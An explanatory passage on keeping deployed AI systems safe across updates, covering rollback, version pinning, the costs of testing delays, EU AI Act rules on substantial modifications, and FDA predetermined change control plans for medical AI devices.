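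Rollback can cause a new failure if other parts of the system have adapted to the update. Suppose a new model writes order numbers in a different format and a shop rewrites its refund function to expect that format. If the provider then restores the old model, the refund function will reject its order numbers. The shop has to restore the old refund function at the same time, which it can do only if it knows the two changes are linked.

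### Keeping a fixed version

Many providers let a deployer request a dated version of a model, whose weights stay the same until the provider retires it. This practice, called *pinning*, gives the deployer time to test a successor before switching. The provider can still change the serving software, which caused the three faults in Claude's answers in 2025.

A system kept on a fixed version also misses repairs. How quickly to install an update depends on how much harm the present flaw does each day. Suppose an update fixes a security flaw that costs £300 a day on average, but has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cost £1,000 a day for 14 days. The update's expected harm is 0.02 × 14 × £1,000 = £280, which is less than the cost of one more day with the flaw. A week of testing that caught 90% of faults would prevent £252 of that expected harm, but leaving the flaw in place for the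 week would cost £2,100. If the update instead improved the assistant's wording, at a benefit of £10 a day, the week's delay would cost £70 and testing would be worthwhile. With these figures, a week of testing is worthwhile if the delay costs less than £36 a day.

These calculations support installing serious security and safety fixes quickly, but they do not justify skipping every check. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with an urgent attempt to protect customers. If engineers had released that change in three stages five minutes apart, most customers would have waited ten minutes longer for protection, and an obvious failure would have appeared in the first stage.

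Providers can make the choice easier by releasing repairs separately from improvements, so that a deployer can get a fix for a dangerous behaviour without also having to accept a new writing style. Some repairs can also be made outside the model. For example, a content filter can block a newly discovered type of attack without changing the pinned weights. The filter is still a change to the system, though, and it can block legitimate questions.

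In medicine, a fixed model is also exposed to drift. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of AI devices in the EU, attributes this drift to changes in patient populations, clinical practice and measurement conditions.

### Evidence on which safeguards work

Much of the recent evidence on AI safeguards comes from experiments with planted faults and from companies' accounts of single incidents. Replay tests of an agent's safety checks did well in one experiment, and sending risky inputs back to the old model clearly helped in one of three simulations. These results show that the safeguards can work under conditions the researchers chose, but they don't show how many failures the safeguards prevent in a working product.

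To test stricter checks directly, a study would assign changes at random to them or to ordinary checks and count the failures in each group. Suppose 2% of changes cause a failure with ordinary checks and 0.2% with stricter ones. Even for a tenfold difference, the study would need roughly 500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The shop, with 200 changes a year, would need five years, and by then it would probably have replaced the model, the harness and the checks. A large provider could finish in months. It would have to define a failure in advance and look equally hard for failures in both groups.

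### How the EU decides that a change needs a new review

Regulators who approve a product face the same conflict as its engineers. Companies will postpone repairs if every update needs a new review, but if none does, the product in use will soon differ from the one regulators approved.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, or as safety components of products. The shop's customer-service assistant would not normally be one. A high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. The provider carries out this check itself for most of the listed uses outside product safety. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

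Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The paper applies this definition to an invented retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

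| Change to the hiring system | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, adds their performance data and analyses video recordings | Probably, unless the assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups of people |
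| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, although the risk may change without any new code or data |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on whether the assessment anticipated it |

Several of the unclear cases are routine maintenance, where a deployer most needs a clear rule. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan for these changes must be. A provider therefore has a reason to describe future changes as broadly as it can, so that fewer count as substantial.

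A second hypothetical case from Schnurr shows a gap that better definitions would not close. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The alarm system tolerates larger changes in patients whom the first system rated low-risk. The vendor of the first system updates it on newer data, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Because its scores now mean something slightly different, the alarm system may perform worse, making the combination less safe even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification. To catch this, somebody has to test the two systems together after the update.

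The EU's general product guidance, which Schnurr also describes, lets a manufacturer reuse old test results for aspects that a modification did not affect. This is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but entanglement makes it much harder to identify the unaffected aspects of a language model.

A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and must assess it. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to share documentation, technical access and any known limitations and failure modes with the new provider. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

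The same law postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The transition rules give companies a reason to keep old versions. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A vendor that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. If fixing a serious flaw requires a redesign, the vendor will have to weigh the benefit of the repair against the cost of full compliance.

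### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices ask for approval of future changes along with the device itself. They do this in a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the specific changes they intend to make, the methods they will use to develop, test and install them, and the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA set out these three parts in guidance issued in December 2024. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, confirms that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach.

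*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause) without surgery. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the disease whom the device identifies) and *specificity* (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and final test sets, so that the model could not score well by recognising patients it had seen before. They also compared the two versions within subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin.

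A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by passing a new version only if the data rule out a decline larger than the margin. An ordinary regression test passes a new version unless it finds a decline, so a very small test passes almost anything. With 200 tasks per version, a success rate of 80% and a margin of three percentage points, a new version exactly as good as the old one would pass a non-inferiority test only about one time in nine. The manufacturer therefore has to run a test large enough to rule out such a decline. But the rule applies to averages within a group, so negative flips can still occur for individual patients.

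Such plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 (17%) of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised that year. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

The main limitation is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that this is often impossible for innovative AI devices. It adds that in the EU, where a similar scheme is under discussion for medical devices, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell static models instead. Changes would be especially hard to foresee for a device built on another company's hosted language model. The device's manufacturer can predict that the provider will eventually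 retire the model, but it cannot describe a replacement that does not exist yet. At most, it can decide in advance which tests the replacement must pass.
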